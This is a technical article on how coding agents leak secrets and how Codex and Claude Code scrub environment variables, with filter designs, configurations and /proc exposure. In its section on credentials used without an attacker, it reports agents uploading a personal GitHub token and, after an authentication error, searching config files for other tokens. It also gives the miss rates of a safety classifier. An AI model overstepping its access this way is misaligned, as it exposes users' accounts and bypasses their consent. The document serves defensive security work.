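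Secrets can also leak through screenshots. Developers often ask an agent to summarize a change, attach screenshots of the result and submit it for review. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes how developers at over 300 organizations exposed more than 13,000 internal images publicly on GitHub this way. Some of the images revealed secrets or gave access to live administration pages. The agents were doing what they were asked, and the developers presumably assumed that only their reviewers would see the images. A scanner that searches text won't find a key in a screenshot, and scrubbing environment variables doesn't affect what a web page displays.

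### Debug output in agent skills

In the staging example, the password first entered the context when the agent read a file. A password can also get there when a script prints it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 17,022 agent skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026.

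They narrowed the sample in stages. A keyword search eliminated 8,343 skills that never mention credentials. For the rest, they checked the instructions for language about handling or sending secrets, and the code for credentials passed to a function that transmits, logs or stores them. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran these in a sandbox with fake credentials, held conversations with the agent and monitored the network, and flagged 1,427. Three reviewers then confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

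The 437 careless skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5%) were statements that print or log a credential. Programmers often add such lines while debugging and forget to remove them. When a person runs the script, the key appears briefly in a terminal, but every time an agent runs it, the key is also sent to the model provider.

The 73.5% is a share of issues, and the average careless skill had about three issues, so a few scripts with many print statements could account for a good part of it. With malicious skills included, printing makes up 59% of all 1,708 issues.

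Chen and colleagues classify 89.6% of the affected skills as exploitable, most of them during routine use. How much this matters depends on who can talk to the agent. An agent can reveal a key in its context when somebody asks for it, which is serious if a team or the public shares the agent. On a developer's own laptop, the person asking already owns the key, and the more realistic risk is the extra copies of it at the provider and in the transcript.

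Checking only the code would miss most of these leaks, since the researchers had to read the code and the instructions together to find 76.3% of them. For example, a script that prints its settings might look harmless until one sees that the instructions tell the agent to include the script's output in a report.

The study also found 107 skills with a credential written directly into them. About 72% of these hardcoded cases showed signs of AI-assisted development, which suggests that coding tools reproduce the practice when they write new skills, but doesn't prove that a model inserted the key. Developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases after the researchers reported them. More than 50 forks still contained credentials that were no longer in the original repositories, as with Claude Code's settings file.

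### Tool arguments and logs

A password can also leak through a tool call's arguments, the text that the model puts into the call. If an agent includes a connection string in a message to a colleague or a request to an outside service, the recipient gets the password, and the log of the call may keep it too. Claude Code's saved approvals are an example, because the saved rule records an argument.

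*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that tracks secrets into such places. It covers always-on OpenClaw-type assistants, which run on the user's computer with lasting access to files, credentials and outside services. These assistants run shell commands and load skills much as coding agents do, though they are not strictly coding agents.

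The test, SafeClawArena, has 406 tasks that each simulate an attack. Before a task starts, the researchers plant credentials with unique markers in the agent's workspace. Afterward, a program searches nine output channels for the markers, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, files that store its memory, and the log of the gateway, the process that carries out its tool calls. An agent can therefore fail because a credential is in the log, even if its reply doesn't reveal it.

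The researchers ran the tasks on three platforms with five models. Attacks succeeded in 20% to 70% of tasks, depending on the model and platform. With GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 70% on OpenClaw to 22% on SeClaw, a version with more defenses. Part of the drop occurred because SeClaw leaves out some of the features that the attacks use. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was close to 22% on every platform. The models are several releases old, and because every task involves an attack, the percentages are weak evidence of how often credentials leak in ordinary work.

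The findings about the platforms are likely to stay relevant longer. Niu and colleagues point out that log and memory files can store sensitive content without redaction or access control, and that all outgoing calls use the same set of credentials, whatever prompted them. On platforms without extra defenses, malicious plugins succeeded every time, whichever model was in use. A plugin runs inside the gateway process with that process's privileges, so it can take a credential without any action by the model. For the same reason, removing secrets from the environment passed to shell commands would not protect a key from code running inside the harness.

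### Credentials used without an attacker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster. Anthropic doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that a job on the cluster needed code from a private repository, and the token was the quickest way to get it. The token apparently stayed within the company, but anyone able to read the job's files could then have acted on GitHub as that engineer.

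In a second incident, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking the user, began systematically searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. Anthropic calls this "credential exploration" and objects that the tokens could be intended for a different task. On a typical laptop, such a search would find many credentials.

The log is evidence that these things happen, but not of how often, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of incidents or sessions. Anthropic also selected the entries from its own records. But it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its agents' faults, except to show that a new safety feature was useful.

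That feature, auto mode, passes most shell commands and other risky actions to a classifier, a second model that decides whether the user has authorized them. The classifier's default rules forbid scanning credential stores for usable tokens but permit "standard credential flows". When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, it let through 17%, or about nine. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic's users approve 93% of permission requests, so many developers are probably not checking each command for passwords.

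The classifier checks how an agent uses a secret more closely than how the agent gets it. File reads and text searches with Claude Code's built-in tools run unchecked because they can't change anything. In the staging example, the agent could open the .env file, and the password would first reach the classifier in a database command.

### Misbehavior or a reasonable reading of the task

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, an attacker may have planted instructions, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to overeagerness, and wrote that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

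The agent in the search arguably did nothing very strange. The user wanted a task finished and had given the agent a shell with their own access. Engineers who hit an authentication error often try another token they have. Nothing in an environment variable shows which task it is for, and the harness passes all of them to every command, which looks a lot like permission. The agent can't distinguish a token the user provided deliberately from one they forgot about years ago.

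The authentication error weakens this defense. It often means that the service has refused the credential, and an agent that tries others until one works is treating a decision about access as an obstacle. An engineer who does the same usually knows what the second token is for and is accountable for the result, whereas the agent doesn't know what the token is for or what it gives access to. The agent could have asked in a single message.

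Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Taken literally, this strict standard would stop an agent from using the GitHub login to open a pull request the user had asked for, so the classifier makes an exception for standard credential flows. A sensible boundary is probably close to that exception. An agent that uses a tool's usual login for the requested task is interpreting the task reasonably, even if the developer forgot the login was there. Searching the machine for a substitute credential goes beyond the task, even if the agent is trying to help. The uploaded GitHub token is harder to classify, because the engineer may well have wanted the job to run but probably didn't want a personal token left on a cluster.

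The classifier's errors suggest that consent is hard to judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history, or treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

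## How environment-variable scrubbing decides what to remove

Scrubbing avoids the question of what the user consented to, because a command can't use a variable it never received. Before starting a command, the harness sorts the environment variables into those it will pass on and those it will remove. This sorting is crude because the harness usually has no information about what the command needs or what each value gives access to.

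### Scrubbing as a function

Scrubbing takes the parent process's environment and produces the subprocess's environment. The subprocess normally receives some of the parent's variables unchanged, plus any values the developer has told the harness to set.

The variables a command receives depend on which process counts as its parent. Codex can run commands on a remote machine, and it used to build their environment on the machine running the agent, then send all the resulting variables to the remote one. Remote commands could therefore receive the agent machine's HOME and PATH, and presumably any secret the filter had missed. OpenAI has since changed Codex so that the remote machine starts from its own environment and applies the filter there.

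The technique is older than coding agents. The Unix command sudo, which runs a program as another user, has lists of variables to keep and to delete. Fromager, a tool that builds Python packages, uses similar rules when it runs third-party build scripts. Its documentation mentions that scrubbing also makes builds easier to reproduce, because stray variables can change compiler flags or language settings without warning.

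### Three designs

An allowlist is a list of variables that may pass. The harness starts from an empty environment and copies only those:

```
function allowlist(parent, allowed):
    child = empty environment
    for each name in allowed:
        if parent has name:
            child[name] = parent[name]
    return child
```

koda-sandbox, a Rust library that runs commands in a sandbox, works this way. It clears everything, then restores PATH and a fixed set of variables for language, user identity, temporary folders and network proxies. It adds a few more depending on the first word of the command. A command that starts with cargo, Rust's build tool, gets two variables that locate Rust's files, and a command that starts with ls doesn't. This keeps each list short, but a command that first changes folder and then calls cargo starts with cd, so it would presumably miss out.

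An allowlist can still let credentials through. When Bernstein launches Claude Code, it passes the variables on a base list plus ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, and drops DATABASE_URL and the Amazon secret. But the base list includes SSH_AUTH_SOCK, so the agent can still log in to servers with the developer's SSH keys. Bernstein also filters only once, when it launches the agent, so Claude Code passes the Anthropic key to every shell command unless it does its own filtering.

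A denylist is a list of variables that may not pass, and everything else does:

```
function denylist(parent, denied):
    child = copy of parent
    for each name in denied:
        remove name from child
    return child
```

A denylist rarely breaks anything because it leaves unlisted variables in place, but it therefore misses any credential that nobody thought to list. The koda-sandbox documentation calls denylists a "footgun" because every new framework introduces new credential names.

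The third design tries to recognize secrets by what they look like. It compares each name, each value or both with a set of patterns, and usually has a list of safe names that it never removes:

```
function match(parent, name_patterns, value_patterns, safe_names):
    child = copy of parent
    for each name, value in parent:
        if name is in safe_names:
            continue
        if name fits name_patterns or value fits value_patterns:
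            remove name from child
    return child
```

Small differences in the patterns change which variables match. deerbox, a sandbox program for agents, flags names that contain _KEY, _TOKEN, _SECRET or _PASSWORD, among others. Because these patterns start with an underscore, deerbox does not flag TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM, a harmless setting, but it also misses PGPASSWORD, which holds a password. Without the underscore, the patterns would match both.

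Matching on values can catch secrets with uninformative names. For example, a pattern for addresses of the form user:password@host would find a password in the value of DATABASE_URL, even though the name doesn't suggest one. Matching on names would catch PGPASSWORD, but matching on values might not, because the value may be the kind of password that the repository scanners in Apiiro's study missed. Both methods miss SSH_AUTH_SOCK because its name is obscure and its value is an ordinary file path.

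Some tools match values later, in the output. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code* describes a wrapper that gives Claude Code the real variables and replaces any matching value in its output with a marker. Because the wrapper has the exact values, it doesn't need rules for recognizing secrets. Unlike scrubbing, redaction leaves the credential available to the command, so it would not stop an agent from changing a production database. It also depends on an exact match, so it may miss a password that a program prints in URL-encoded form.

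### The order of Codex's rules

Codex combines these designs in the shell_environment_policy block of its configuration file. The order of the steps matters because a later step can undo an earlier one.

1. **inherit** chooses the starting point. "all" copies the parent's whole environment, "core" copies a small set such as PATH, HOME, USER and SHELL, and "none" starts empty.
2. **The default excludes** remove every variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in upper or lower case. They apply only if ignore_default_excludes is false.
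3. **exclude** removes names that fit the developer's own patterns, such as everything that starts with AWS_.
4. **set** adds variables or replaces their values.
5. **include_only**, if it has any entries, removes every variable that fits none of them, including those from the previous step.

Some descriptions reverse the last two steps and apply set after the include filters. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* said that set values always win, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, also places set last. The newest edition, OpenAI's *示例配置*, says that include filters can still remove values from set, and the code change for remote machines uses the same order.

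The difference affects an example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. The example starts from an empty environment, sets PATH to /usr/bin and MY_FLAG to 1, and excludes names that start with AWS_ or AZURE_. Its include list contains PATH and HOME.

In the newer order, only PATH remains. HOME is missing because the environment starts empty and nothing sets it. The fourth step adds MY_FLAG and the fifth removes it. The two exclude patterns remove nothing. A developer who copied this example would have a safe environment, but might spend some time working out why MY_FLAG is missing. PATH could also cause problems, because many developers install programming languages outside /usr/bin.

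OpenAI now treats exclude and include_only as legacy options. A newer table called filters marks each pattern as "exclude" or "include", and any "include" entry turns the policy into an allowlist. OpenAI warns against using both forms in the same configuration layer.

A shell can also restore a variable that the policy removed. Codex has an experimental option, off by default, to run commands through the user's shell profile. By default, it also allows login shells on request, and these read start-up files. If one of those files exports a token, the new shell sets the token again after the filter has run. OpenAI lists disabling login shells as optional hardening.

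MCP servers have separate rules. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes one option for values to pass to a local server and another for additional variables to "whitelist" from the parent. This suggests that a server gets only a basic set of variables and any others the developer names. Shell commands, by contrast, get nearly all variables unless the developer changes the defaults.

### How Codex's defaults became more permissive

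OpenAI introduced the policy in May 2025 because Codex was passing OPENAI_API_KEY, which only the harness needs, to every command it ran. Initially, inherit defaulted to "core", an allowlist of basic variables, and a filter that matched patterns in variable names was on as a second check.

A later code change switched the default from "core" to "all". OpenAI called the "core" default "too clever" and noted that users could control the environment themselves when they launch Codex. That works for most secrets, but not for the key that prompted the policy, Codex's own API key. If Codex reads that key from a variable, the developer can't remove it at launch without locking Codex out of the model. Only a filter between the harness and its subprocesses can let Codex read the key while hiding it from the subprocesses. The name filter was still on at that point, so it continued to remove OPENAI_API_KEY.

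The documentation then changed again. OpenAI's sample file listed the default for ignore_default_excludes as false in May 2026, but the September copy lists it as true, which turns off the name filter. The documented defaults are therefore now inherit = "all" and no automatic filtering. If a developer launches Codex from a shell with ten variables and has no policy in the configuration file, Codex passes all ten to every command it runs.

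The sample file adds to the confusion because it sets the option to false, the opposite of the default it states. Copying the block therefore turns on the filter, which is off by default. Many older guides still describe the filter as automatic. Since the defaults have changed twice, it seems safest to set both options explicitly in the configuration file.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the hosted version of Codex removes configured secrets before the agent's phase of the session starts, rather than choosing variables by name. This is stricter than Anthropic's cloud sessions, where every variable from the settings dialog stays in place while Claude works, but the Codex agent can't run a test that needs one of the secrets.

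### Claude Code's scrub setting and deny list

Claude Code has two ways to remove environment variables, which differ in which variables they remove and which processes they cover. The broader one is controlled by the environment variable CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB and is off unless a developer sets it to 1. According to Anthropic, it removes Anthropic and cloud credentials, other credentials that Claude Code recognizes, and credentials inside package registry URLs. Registry URLs need separate handling because companies with private packages sometimes put a username and password in the address, and the name of the variable holding it doesn't indicate that it contains a secret.

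The scrub setting covers shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks (commands the developer has told Claude Code to run at fixed points, such as before each edit). This coverage matters because hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. The setting also isolates processes on Linux and makes Claude Code ignore any configuration that turns off the sandbox's file restrictions.

The same breadth can break an MCP server. A server that relies on inheriting an Amazon key would start normally but fail to authenticate. Skverer found that most servers with API keys read them from environment variables, which suggests that developers should test their servers after turning the setting on.

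The description clearly covers the Anthropic key and the Amazon credentials in the ten-variable example, but a phrase like "other recognized credentials" leaves it unclear whether PGPASSWORD or DATABASE_URL would be removed. A developer can find out by asking Claude Code to run a command that prints only the names of its variables. Printing the values too would put any secret that survived scrubbing into the context.

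The narrower method is the sandbox.credentials block, in which a developer lists variables with the mode "deny". Claude Code unsets those variables before each sandboxed command. Anthropic states that this list has no built-in entries, so a developer who turns on the sandbox and lists nothing gets no scrubbing from it. (The same block can also mask a variable, so that a command sees a placeholder.)

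The list covers sandboxed shell commands only, and the sandbox is off by default. Even with the sandbox on, a command can end up outside it in several ways:

- The developer may have excluded the command because it doesn't work in the sandbox, as sometimes happens with Docker.
- Claude may retry a failed command without the sandbox, subject to the usual approval rules.
- If the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

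In each case, the deny list no longer applies, and the command receives the variables again unless the scrub setting removes them. The second case is the most awkward because a command that fails without its token could prompt a retry outside the sandbox, where the token is present. One setting forbids unsandboxed retries, and another makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox is unavailable, but excluded commands still run outside the sandbox.

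Claude Code merges the deny-list entries from every settings file that the session loads, and no file can remove an entry that another added. A team can therefore commit a list of denied variables with the project, and developers can add to it in their personal settings. The list contains variable names but not their values, so publishing it does little harm.

A developer can use both methods. The scrub setting removes the credentials Anthropic knows about from nearly everything Claude Code starts, and the deny list removes those only the developer knows about, at least for sandboxed commands.

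### The ten variables after filtering

The next table applies two filters to the ten variables from the developer's shell. The first starts from the full environment and removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. The second keeps only variables on an allowlist like Codex's "core", which includes PATH and HOME but none of the other eight.

| Variable | Grants access? | Name filter | Allowlist |
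|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | No | Keeps | Keeps |
| HOME | No | Keeps | Keeps |
| ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Yes | Removes | Removes |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Yes | Removes | Removes |
| AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID | Yes, with the next one | Removes | Removes |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | Yes | Removes | Removes |
| DATABASE_URL | Yes | Keeps | Removes |
| PGPASSWORD | Yes | Keeps | Removes |
| SSH_AUTH_SOCK | Yes | Keeps | Removes |
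| TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM | No | Removes | Removes |

The name filter removes four of the seven variables that grant access, along with the harmless TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM. It leaves the other three, DATABASE_URL, PGPASSWORD and SSH_AUTH_SOCK, so a command can still reach the database and any server that accepts the developer's SSH keys. The command may also still reach GitHub, because many developers register an SSH key there and git can push with that key even without GITHUB_TOKEN.

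This filter is poorly suited to the leaks that Apiiro counted. Database passwords were the most common secret in the published settings files, and common names for database credentials contain none of the filter's three words.

*The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends a longer exclude list that includes names starting with AWS_, names containing PASSWORD, and the variables DATABASE_URL and REDIS_URL. Together with the name filter, this list removes six of the seven variables that grant access, leaving only SSH_AUTH_SOCK.

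Without the name filter, the same list removes only four of the seven. It has no pattern for GITHUB_TOKEN or ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, since Vaughan expected the automatic filter to catch them. A developer who copied only the exclude list into a current version of Codex would pass both to every command. Vaughan's full configuration avoids this because it also sets inherit to "core", which keeps all seven out before the patterns apply and makes the long list only a backup.

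A denylist of exactly the seven names would remove every variable that grants access and keep the three harmless ones. But whoever writes it has to know what is in the shell, and adding an eleventh variable can make the list incomplete. If that variable is REDIS_URL with a password in it, the denylist lets it through. The allowlist would remove it, but it would also remove a harmless eleventh variable that the build needs.

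The allowlist removes all seven, but it breaks more of the developer's work. Suppose the agent runs the following tests and scripts for the web application, and none of them can read a copy of the missing credential from a file.

| What the agent runs | What it needs | With the name filter | With the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that format dates and prices | PATH | Pass | Pass |
| Tests that query the database | DATABASE_URL | Pass | Fail |
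| A script that resets the database with psql | PGPASSWORD | Works | Fails |
| A test that uploads a file to Amazon's storage | The Amazon key pair | Fails | Fails |
| A test that sends a prompt to Claude | ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Fails | Fails |
| Installation of a private package over SSH | SSH_AUTH_SOCK | Works | Fails |

With the allowlist, only the formatting tests pass. The name filter lets the database tests pass, which makes it look more practical, but it does so by leaving the database credentials available to the command. If DATABASE_URL points to production, those tests run against real customer data, and the worst outcome in the table is that the reset script succeeds and resets the production database.

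Removing TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM probably doesn't make any test fail. The library falls back to its default, which may slow the tests or trigger a warning. An error like this is minor but can be confusing, because the variable doesn't appear anywhere in the developer's configuration.

### Missed secrets and broken builds

A filter can wrongly keep a variable that grants access or wrongly remove one that a command needs. Making the filter stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. No set of names or patterns avoids both, because commands need some variables that also grant access, such as DATABASE_URL.

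If a filter removes a variable that a build needs, the build fails and the developer complains, but if it keeps a secret, everything works and the developer may never learn that the secret was exposed. Over time, hearing complaints about only one kind of mistake pushes a product toward weaker filtering. Codex's history fits this pattern. Each change to its defaults let more variables through, although OpenAI has explained only the first change this way.

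Complaints about overly strict filters are reasonable because the failures can be hard to diagnose. Vaughan cites a report from users whose tools needed GITHUB_TOKEN or SENTRY_API_TOKEN and failed silently under Codex's name filter. The same command works in the developer's own terminal, where the token is set, so a missing variable is not an obvious cause. The agent may not know that the variable was removed either, and could waste several turns on the wrong cause. A harness could prevent much of this by giving the agent the names of the variables it removed.

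Codex had a similar problem with variables that aren't secrets. Those that start with LD_ control which libraries Linux loads into a program, so an attacker who controls one can insert code. Codex used to strip them from its own process at launch, so its subprocesses never received them. No inherit setting could have restored them, because the filter can only pass on what the parent process has. The engineer Fitch traced broken workflows to this measure and argued that maximum hardening should be opt-in. OpenAI removed the measure from the command-line tool but kept it in a separate proxy program, where fewer people depend on such variables.

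According to its *Environment Filtering Reference*, Assay, a security tool for MCP servers and agents, removes secrets by default but removes variables such as LD_PRELOAD only in strict mode or when the developer asks for it. A developer can also allow individual variables through. Treating the two groups separately makes sense because removing a secret limits what a command can access, while removing LD_PRELOAD guards against someone tampering with the command.

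How strict a filter should be probably depends on who writes it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't know what their users keep in their shells or what their users' builds need, so a strict default would break many projects. The developer of a single application can find out what it needs in an afternoon by starting with an allowlist and adding a name each time something fails. The vendors' permissive defaults are therefore understandable, but they are a poor guide for a particular project.

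### Harmless test values

When a command needs a variable but not the real secret, the developer can give it a substitute. Most tests that read DATABASE_URL need some database with the right tables, not the production one. The developer can run PostgreSQL on the laptop with a worthless password and have the harness set the variable to that address. In Codex, the policy might look like this:

```
[shell_environment_policy]
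inherit = "core"
ignore_default_excludes = false

[shell_environment_policy.set]
DATABASE_URL = "postgresql://test:test@localhost/app_test"
PGPASSWORD = "test"
TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM = "false"
```

A command now receives PATH, HOME and the three variables in the last block. The database tests pass again and the reset script works, but both act on a disposable database. If the agent prints the password, the copies held by the provider and in the transcript are useless to a thief who can't reach that laptop.

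Because `set` is applied after the exclusions, the developer can also use it to supply dummy values for variables that the filter removes. For example, `AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID` can contain a made-up key if the upload test uses a local imitation of Amazon's storage. If the policy also has an include list, that list must name these variables, or the last step removes them.

In Claude Code, the env block in the settings files can supply the test value. Anthropic notes that the block can set a variable to an empty string but can't delete it, and that subprocesses inherit the empty value. A working test address is better, because an application may treat an empty DATABASE_URL as malformed and stop. Values in the block also apply to the harness itself, so this method suits application settings but not the key Claude Code uses to reach the model.

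Setting a variable to a test value can be safer than removing it. Many libraries that load .env files don't overwrite a variable that already has a value, so a test address in DATABASE_URL stays in place. If the filter removes DATABASE_URL instead, the application may load the real address from .env.

Substitutes also give the agent less reason to search for other credentials, which one agent in Anthropic's log did after an authentication error. A filter that removes secrets without replacing them will cause more authentication errors. With a working test database, the agent can finish the task without searching.

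Some tasks, such as opening a pull request on GitHub or finding out why a page is slow on the staging server, need the real service rather than a made-up token or a local database. For such a task, the developer can let one credential through, ideally one with narrow permissions, or have a proxy add it to requests so that the command never holds it.

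## What a command can still reach after its environment is scrubbed

Even a filter that removes every credential changes only the copy of the environment that the command receives. The harness keeps its own copy, and so do other programs that the developer started from the same shell. The files that set the variables are still on the disk. Some programs also carry out requests from anyone who can connect to them, so a command can use them without seeing a secret. The table lists a boundary that closes each gap.

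| What a command can still reach | Why scrubbing misses it | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Environments of other processes, on Linux | Each process has its own copy | A separate process namespace or user account |
| Values in a .env file | The program loads them after the filter has run | Blocking reads of the file, or keeping only test values in it |
| Exports in shell startup files | A new shell sets them again | No login shells, or no secrets in those files |
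| SSH agent | Its socket exists with or without the variable | Blocking sockets in the sandbox |
| Logged-in tools and MCP servers | They find their own logins | A container or virtual machine without those logins |
| System keychain | Once unlocked, it serves the user's programs | A separate user account or virtual machine |
| Docker socket | It gives access to the whole machine | A virtual machine with its own Docker |
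| Cloud machine identity | Credentials arrive over the network | A network rule that blocks the metadata address |

### Starting environments in /proc

Linux presents information about running processes as files in a folder called /proc. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), each process's environ file contains the environment variables the program started with and doesn't reflect changes the program makes later.

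So if a harness reads its API key at launch and then deletes the variable, the key normally stays in the harness's file. Claude Code adds values from the env block in its settings files after it starts, so those values shouldn't appear in its own file, but they do appear in the files of subprocesses that inherit them. Similarly, a token that .bashrc exports is usually missing from the shell's own file but present in the file of every program started from that shell, including the harness.

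The kernel applies the same kind of check to these files as it does to debuggers. Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* lists the conditions:

1. A process can always read its own file.
2. To read another's, it must have the same user and group IDs, or hold a privilege called CAP_SYS_PTRACE, which ordinary users' programs don't normally have.
3. The other process must be "dumpable", an attribute that programs can turn off to protect themselves.
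4. The kernel's security modules must also agree. The one that always runs refuses if the other process has privileges that the reader lacks.

A harness and its commands normally run under the same user, so they meet the second condition. A command that never received ANTHROPIC_API_KEY may therefore be able to read it from the harness's file. *Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, mentions that ssh-agent, which holds a developer's SSH keys, turns off the dumpable attribute but many programs don't.

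Yama, a security module that restricts debugging, doesn't close this gap. By default, it stops a process from attaching to another process that it didn't start. But the kernel treats opening an environ file as reading, not attaching, and Yama doesn't restrict reading. When GitHub tested its own agent environment, processes under one user could read each other's starting environments, but the kernel refused direct access to each other's memory.

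### A separate process namespace

On Linux, Claude Code's scrub setting, CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB, also runs Bash subprocesses in a separate PID namespace, a group of processes with its own set of process IDs. Anthropic says this prevents the subprocesses from reading host environments through /proc. Arch Linux's *pid namespaces* explains that processes inside the namespace can't see those in the parent namespace, while the parent can see them. The harness can therefore still manage its commands.

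The command also needs a newly mounted /proc. According to Debian's manual, /proc shows the processes visible to the process that mounted it, so the old mount would still list the host's processes inside the new namespace.

The drawback is that ps, pgrep and kill can no longer list or signal processes on the host. If the developer has a web server running in another terminal and asks the agent to restart it, the agent can't find it with ps. The agent might conclude that the server isn't running and try to start a second one, which would fail because the port is taken. The developer then has to stop the server by hand. This seems acceptable for most projects, but it could tempt someone who works with many background processes to turn off the whole setting, including the scrubbing.

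Anthropic added the scrub setting before the namespace. Claude Code Digest (2026) described the setting on March 25, and All Things How lists the namespace just after version 2.1.97, which came out on April 8. For at least two weeks, then, the setting removed credentials from a command's environment but probably left the harness's copy readable on Linux.

The namespace also covers less than the scrubbing does. Anthropic describes it only for Bash subprocesses, whereas scrubbing also removes variables from hooks and local MCP servers, which presumably still see the host's processes. The namespace also doesn't affect Claude Code's Read tool, which runs inside the harness, and a process can always read its own environment. Claude Code Daily Briefing (2026) reports a June 5 analysis by Microsoft's security team, which found that the Read tool lacked Bash's isolation and could expose ANTHROPIC_API_KEY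 in an automated workflow. Preventing this requires a rule on file reads.

Claude Code's sandbox normally hides other processes on Linux too, because it mounts a fresh /proc. It can't do this in a container without special privileges, so it fails to start there. Anthropic offers a setting, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, that reuses the container's existing /proc, but warns that this exposes process information. It recommends the setting only if the container already provides enough isolation.

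A container can keep commands away from the developer's laptop, but if the harness runs inside the same container, its key is in there too. GitHub's *Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like pre-exec environment material* records this problem in an agent container, where one process could read variables intended for another. A developer who needs the weaker setting could keep the key out of the container, for example with a credential broker.

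The scrub setting removes variables from subprocesses on every platform, but Anthropic describes the process isolation only for Linux. macOS and Windows lack Linux's /proc, but both have other ways for one program to inspect another, so the lack of /proc doesn't mean the harness's environment is hidden. The macOS sandbox uses Apple's Seatbelt framework to limit files and network connections. Native Windows has no sandbox, and Anthropic recommends WSL2 (Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows), a container or a virtual machine.

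If the harness reads its key from a store such as the macOS Keychain, the key isn't in its starting environment. Running the agent under a separate user account helps protect the developer's other programs, because they no longer share a user ID with the agent, but the harness and its commands still run under the same account.

### Grith's system-call trace

In *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads*, the security company Grith traced how often two harnesses, Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex CLI 0.113.0, opened these files during the same small job. Each had to add input validation to one route of a Node.js web service, about 20 lines of code in one file. The machine ran Ubuntu 24.04, and the session's log files date from March 10, 2026. Grith used strace to record the requests that each harness and all its subprocesses made to the kernel.

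In one run, Claude Code tried to open the environ files of 752 processes and succeeded with 256. In a second run, it opened 254 of 756. Codex didn't try to open any. Grith says that the files Claude Code opened were those of all the processes running under the current user, which fits the kernel's rules. These processes included 56 Firefox processes, 27 terminal sessions and a database client. They also included seven other Claude Code processes and four Codex processes, which are the most relevant to scrubbing because they show that another program under the same account could open a harness's starting environment. Whether any of those files contained an API key would depend on how the developer had logged in.

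The headline term is "reads", but the trace recorded only files being opened. It doesn't show what Claude Code did with the contents, or give any sign that they reached the model or left the machine. Grith sells a product that intercepts such requests, and was about to launch it, but it published its scripts and said the behavior wasn't malicious.

On Linux, a program launched from a terminal receives its variables from the shell at launch. Grith's innocent explanation, that Claude Code searches /proc because it has no other way to get the variables of the shell that started it, therefore can't be right as stated. The shell's own environ file would also usually lack anything that .bashrc exported.

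A more likely cause is an ordinary list of running processes. Grith also saw Claude Code read the name, state and command line of every process, which such a list needs. Some versions of ps have opened every environ file even when the output didn't require it, and a ps command started by Claude Code would appear in the trace. This explanation would be equally innocent, but the trace can't confirm it.

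Since the trace, Claude Code's command-line program has moved to a native binary, in version 2.1.113 on April 17, and gained the namespace option, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*. Grith's later *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times* tested Claude Code 2.1.250 and Codex 0.149.1, but counted other things, such as new processes and network lookups. The figure of 752 therefore describes one old version on one machine and shouldn't be quoted as current behavior.

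Codex's zero means only that Codex didn't open the files during this task. A command it started might still have been able to open them.

### Variables that return after the filter

The harness scrubs the environment before a program starts, but the program can then add variables to its own environment, as the developer's web application does when it loads DATABASE_URL from .env. The harness doesn't monitor what the program does with its environment after launch.

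Cloud tools get their credentials back in a similar way. koda-sandbox, the Rust library with the strict allowlist, removes the Amazon secret but gives the aws command the variables that name a profile and the location of the credentials file. According to comments in its code, the tool then reads its credentials from that file, and a separate file policy is responsible for allowing or blocking the read. Without such a policy, a command that starts with aws would work much as it did before scrubbing.

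Shell startup files are a less obvious source of secrets, because the developer may not know that the harness runs them. In Grith's March trace, Codex read /etc/profile and every script in /etc/profile.d before each command. In the later test, Grith asked the agents only to reply with the word "ok", but Codex still started seven login shells per session. Each one would restore any token exported in the developer's profile. Claude Code started no login shells in that test. The startup files on Grith's machine contained no secrets, only hooks for version managers and package tools.

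If DATABASE_URL is already set to a harmless test value, loading a .env file usually leaves it unchanged, but an export line in a startup file overwrites it. For startup files, the better fix is to turn off login shells in Codex or to move the secrets into a separate file that the developer loads only when needed. For .env, the developer can keep test values in the project folder and store the production values elsewhere.

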